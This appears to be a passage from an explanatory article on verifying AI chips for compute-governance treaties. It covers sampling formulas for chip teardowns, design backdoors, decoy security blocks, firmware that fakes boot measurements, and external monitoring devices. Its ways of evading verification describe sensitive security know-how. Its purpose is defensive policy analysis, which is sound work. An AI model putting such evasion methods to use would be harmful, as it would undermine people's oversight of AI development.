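| Step | Options | Starred as ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the design | Use open-source components; publish the design; use a designer and factory that the verifier trusts; disclose the design confidentially | None |
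| Check that real chips match it | Delayer, scan and verify the circuits of a random sample; oversee manufacturing | All |
| Test the design for flaws | Prove mathematically that a narrow part of it is correct; hire experts to attack it; run standard tests | All |
| Deal with the flaws | Verify by methods that do not depend on the hardware; stop using the flawed hardware; cancel compromised keys | Only the first |

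Every option that involves examining a chip or its design has a star, but disclosure does not, although it may be the hardest step politically. Baker and colleagues warn that the whole process could be slow and expensive, especially if a country has to replace many of its chips.

To check that a chip matches its design, a lab has to compare the manufactured chip with the disclosed layout, as the Bochum researchers did for one layer. It also has to compare that layout with the disclosed netlist, because the layout could contain circuits that are not in the netlist. A lab could make this second comparison by circuit extraction, as Chipworks did with its encryption chip, or by rerunning the software that turns the engineers' code into a netlist and then a layout. Rerunning the software needs no microscope, but the result may differ each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000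 processor cores, according to an Amazon figure that the paper cites.

One version of this problem is deciding whether a scanned layout matches the code that describes the hardware, which the paper lists among the field's main open challenges. AI agents have recently turned clean netlists back into readable code. This is promising for a small security block, but nobody has shown that it would work for a GPU.

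A teardown might also help check how fast a chip is. Some plans use the number and speed of a country's chips to estimate how much training it could have done, and a dishonest designer could misstate the speed. Comparing the chip with familiar ones would give a rough estimate. For a precise figure, Baker and colleagues suggest delayering and scanning the chip to work out how many operations it can do per clock cycle, and measuring the clock speed separately.

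### How many chips to open

Suppose that someone has altered a share *f* of the chips in a stock, and that inspectors pick *n* chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of being an unaltered chip, so the probability that all of them are unaltered is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of including at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the inspectors need

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

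A sample of 299 chips is enough if 1% of the chips are altered, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. When the altered share *f* is small, the required sample is about 3 / *f*.

The total number of chips affects the formula only through *f*. Baker uses the same formula with *f* = *M* / *N*, where *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation would need and *N* is the number in the stock. If a violation takes 10,000 chips, they make up 1% of a stock of a million but only 0.1% of a stock of ten million. Inspectors therefore have to examine more chips as production grows, unless *M* grows too.

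In Baker's example, the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year during inventories and checks another 25,000 seals, so examining 580,000 chips would be a few times the agency's current workload.

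Shavit's version replaces *f* with the chance that a chip both took part in the forbidden training run and saved a fingerprint of it. For a stock of 10 million chips and a run of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates roughly 232,000 inspections a year, which would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Both estimates are for inspections that a chip survives. Baker assumes that each inspection puts 100 chips out of use for a day, whereas a teardown destroys one. At $30,000 for an H100, the price that Baker and colleagues use, 299 chips would cost about $9 million and 2,995 about $90 million, excluding lab work. But a million such chips would cost $30 billion, so the price of the samples is unlikely to stop two governments from agreeing.

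A small stock is more of a problem. The formula assumes that inspectors return each chip before picking the next, which hardly matters when there are millions. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, ten of them altered, inspectors who did not return the chips would need 258 for the same 95% chance, and would destroy about a quarter of the data centre's chips. It would make more sense to sample from a country's whole stock, or from the factory's output before the chips are sold.

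The formula also assumes that the selection is random. Inspectors need a complete list of chips to choose from, and the prover must not be able to influence the choice or substitute another chip afterwards. A chip missing from the list cannot be picked, which is one reason Baker and Shavit both want to track chips from the factory onwards.

Finally, the formula gives only the chance that the sample includes an altered chip, which the lab must then recognise. If the lab does so with probability *d*, the inspectors should replace *f* with *f* × *d*. With *d* = 0.5, the success rate for replaced cells on the smallest Bochum chips, the sample for a 1% alteration doubles from 299 to 598. Nobody has measured *d* for a current AI accelerator, so any sample size given for one depends on a guess about *d*.

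Suppose inspectors open 299 chips and find no alterations. If their detection really was perfect, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the chips were altered, but they cannot say that none were. In a stock of ten million, 0.5% would be 50,000 chips, enough for a serious violation by Baker's estimate.

Inspection destroys the sampled chips, so the chips that remain in use are ones nobody has opened. The sample is evidence about them only if they were made in the same way and have not changed since. Someone could alter a chip after the inspectors leave, so Baker also wants cameras and repeated inspections for tampering.

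### Honest copies of a dishonest design

If the designer put a backdoor in every chip, however, *f* is 1 and any chip the lab opens will contain it. But if the disclosed layout also contains the backdoor, every chip the lab opens will match the layout perfectly.

Baker and colleagues accept that the verifier must also check the disclosed design for backdoors. One method they suggest is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit behaves as specified. It takes a lot of labour and is hard to apply to complex hardware, so they suggest it for a narrow part of the design. They expect AI to reduce the labour. But a proof covers only the specified properties, so the verifier would still need experts to look for unwanted functions outside the specification.

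People at the chipmaker might know about a change even if a lab missed it. One of the paper's interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's masks, because the software enforces approvals and several people have to sign off. This is a good argument for whistleblower programmes, but it is weaker for a backdoor that was in the design from the beginning, since there might be no unusual change to notice.

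Open designs would help with part of the problem, because anyone, including a government that distrusts the chipmaker, can study a published design for backdoors without asking the chipmaker for access. An interviewee told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security lab does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are much easier to study. OpenTitan, a Google project, has produced an open-source root of trust. Caliptra, another root-of-trust design, comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to integrate Caliptra.

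An open design of this kind mainly helps a teardown by giving the examiner an independent description of what the security block should contain. It doesn't provide a reference layout, because it is mostly code that each chipmaker has to turn into a layout for a particular factory's process. The examiner would also need the chipmaker's layout, or would have to extract the block's netlist and compare it with the code.

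The examiner would also have to look beyond the block, because a chip could contain a perfect copy of an open root of trust that controls nothing. Baker and colleagues warn of such a decoy and say that the verifier must confirm that the block is functionally part of the rest of the chip. In practice, the examiner would have to trace the block's connections to the circuits that load firmware and use the keys, and show that the chip cannot start without the block. An open design would not help with this, because the surrounding circuits belong to the chipmaker.

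Firmware causes a similar difficulty. In secure boot, the firmware takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might report the measurements of a legitimate version. The paper's proposed solution is to delayer and scan the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that holds the first program to run. Chipmakers often fix that program in read-only memory, which analysts can sometimes read from images. If the first program is legitimate, it can check the next program's signature before running it, and each program can check the one after it in the same way, up to the firmware delivered in software updates.

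A valid signature shows only that the holder of the signing key approved the firmware. Shavit notes that a chipmaker could collude with the prover and sign firmware with a backdoor that turns off the logging. The chipmaker may also supply the reference values, as Nvidia does, so Baker and colleagues suggest reducing its role. The verifier and the prover could produce the reference values together by simulating an honest start-up on a computer that keeps each side's data private. They could also revoke the chipmaker's signing key, and perhaps give the verifier the power to approve firmware. Without such measures, a teardown of the boot memory would prove little about what the chip runs afterwards.

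### Speed and trade secrets

Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to a figure the paper cites from ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. If a lab takes months to scan a chip, a prover could finish a forbidden training run before the result arrives. Baker and colleagues reply that labs could do much of the work in parallel. They could examine several sampled chips at once, use many electron beams on the same layer, or take a different layer from each of several copies. They mention machines with 260,000 beams as a sign of what might be possible, although those machines write patterns on masks and do not inspect chips. All of this would require more equipment, and some of it would destroy more chips.

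Taking each layer from a different copy, as Chipworks did, works well when the lab is looking for something the designer put in every chip. But if someone had altered a single layer in 1% of the chips, the lab would notice only if it used an altered chip for that layer. To keep its 95% chance of noticing, it would need 299 chips for each layer. For a chip with 100 layers, that is 29,900 chips, which would cost about $900 million at $30,000 each. Scanning several complete chips side by side avoids this problem.

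The paper also suggests scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. This would save far more time than adding microscopes, but it makes decoys a bigger concern, because inspectors who scan less of the chip can tell less about whether the module controls the rest of it.

Chipmakers object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese experts would want to study Nvidia's designs and American experts would want to study Huawei's. Baker and colleagues argue that better security, and customers' greater confidence in it, would partly compensate the companies. They add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems. The second argument is weak because inspectors would also need to see future designs, which a rival would not have from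 past thefts.

Confidential disclosure might reduce the loss. Software could check a design and return a result without showing the design to anyone. But as the paper notes, this check is only as secure as the computer that runs the software, so the verifier would first need a computer it had some other reason to trust.

Scher and Thiergart would instead let only a small group of experts from each country see the designs, under strict information security. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors in general should get only enough access to determine whether there has been a violation. A stripped-down file like those in the Bochum test might be enough to match a chip to its layout, but not to search for backdoors, which requires understanding what the circuits do.

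Nuclear history gives some reason for optimism. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors also worked close to sensitive material. But inspections under the US–Soviet treaties mostly involved simple measurements. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but studying a complete chip layout may teach an inspector a great deal about how to design a competing chip.

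### The case for separate verification hardware

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in today's AI chips could withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s would cost

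4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion

They also see a conflict in using the same chip to train the model and check the training, because any improvement in security may slow the chip or delay its release, and chipmakers compete mainly on performance.

An alternative proposal is to leave the AI chips as they are and attach separate devices. Network taps would record a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and sensors would measure quantities such as power use. Trusted computers would then check whether the recordings matched what the party being checked had declared. Some versions could be added to chips already in use, which matters because millions of those chips lack features that a treaty might require.

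These devices could be much simpler than a GPU, and their designers could put security before speed. Both sides could agree on one open design. The prover would have its own reason to do teardowns, because it would be letting a rival's equipment into its data centres. The paper suggests that the prover scan the devices for hidden spying or sabotage functions, take apart a random sample for closer inspection, and watch the manufacturing. The verifier would inspect a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures. The same sampling formula applies as for AI chips, but a lab would have a simple device to examine, a published design to compare it with, and no commercial secrets to protect. A simple sensor should also be much cheaper to destroy than an H100.

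Scher and Thiergart favour FlexHEG, which combines a processor like the guarantee processor in Ansari's survey with an enclosure that disables the AI chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate the main design would take two to five years. The processor can be far slower than the AI chip, so it can be simpler and easier to secure. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not put a backdoor in the processor or the enclosure.

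A device outside the chip has a less detailed view and must infer what the chip is doing, so small violations could fall within the margin of error and be missed. Tapping the fastest links would require changes to connections that belong to companies such as Nvidia. A link that carries a terabyte per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every second, so the taps could store only a small part of the traffic. Full coverage might require one device for every AI chip, or millions of devices. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security hardware also has a poor record, although they expect its problems to be easier to solve.

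For an agreement in the near future, they consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available methods. They want the technical methods tested in pilot projects, and then attacked by world-class experts, before the devices are mass-produced. As of early 2025, most of the research challenges they list were receiving little or no work. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, less than half the price of the 299 H100s in the sampling example.
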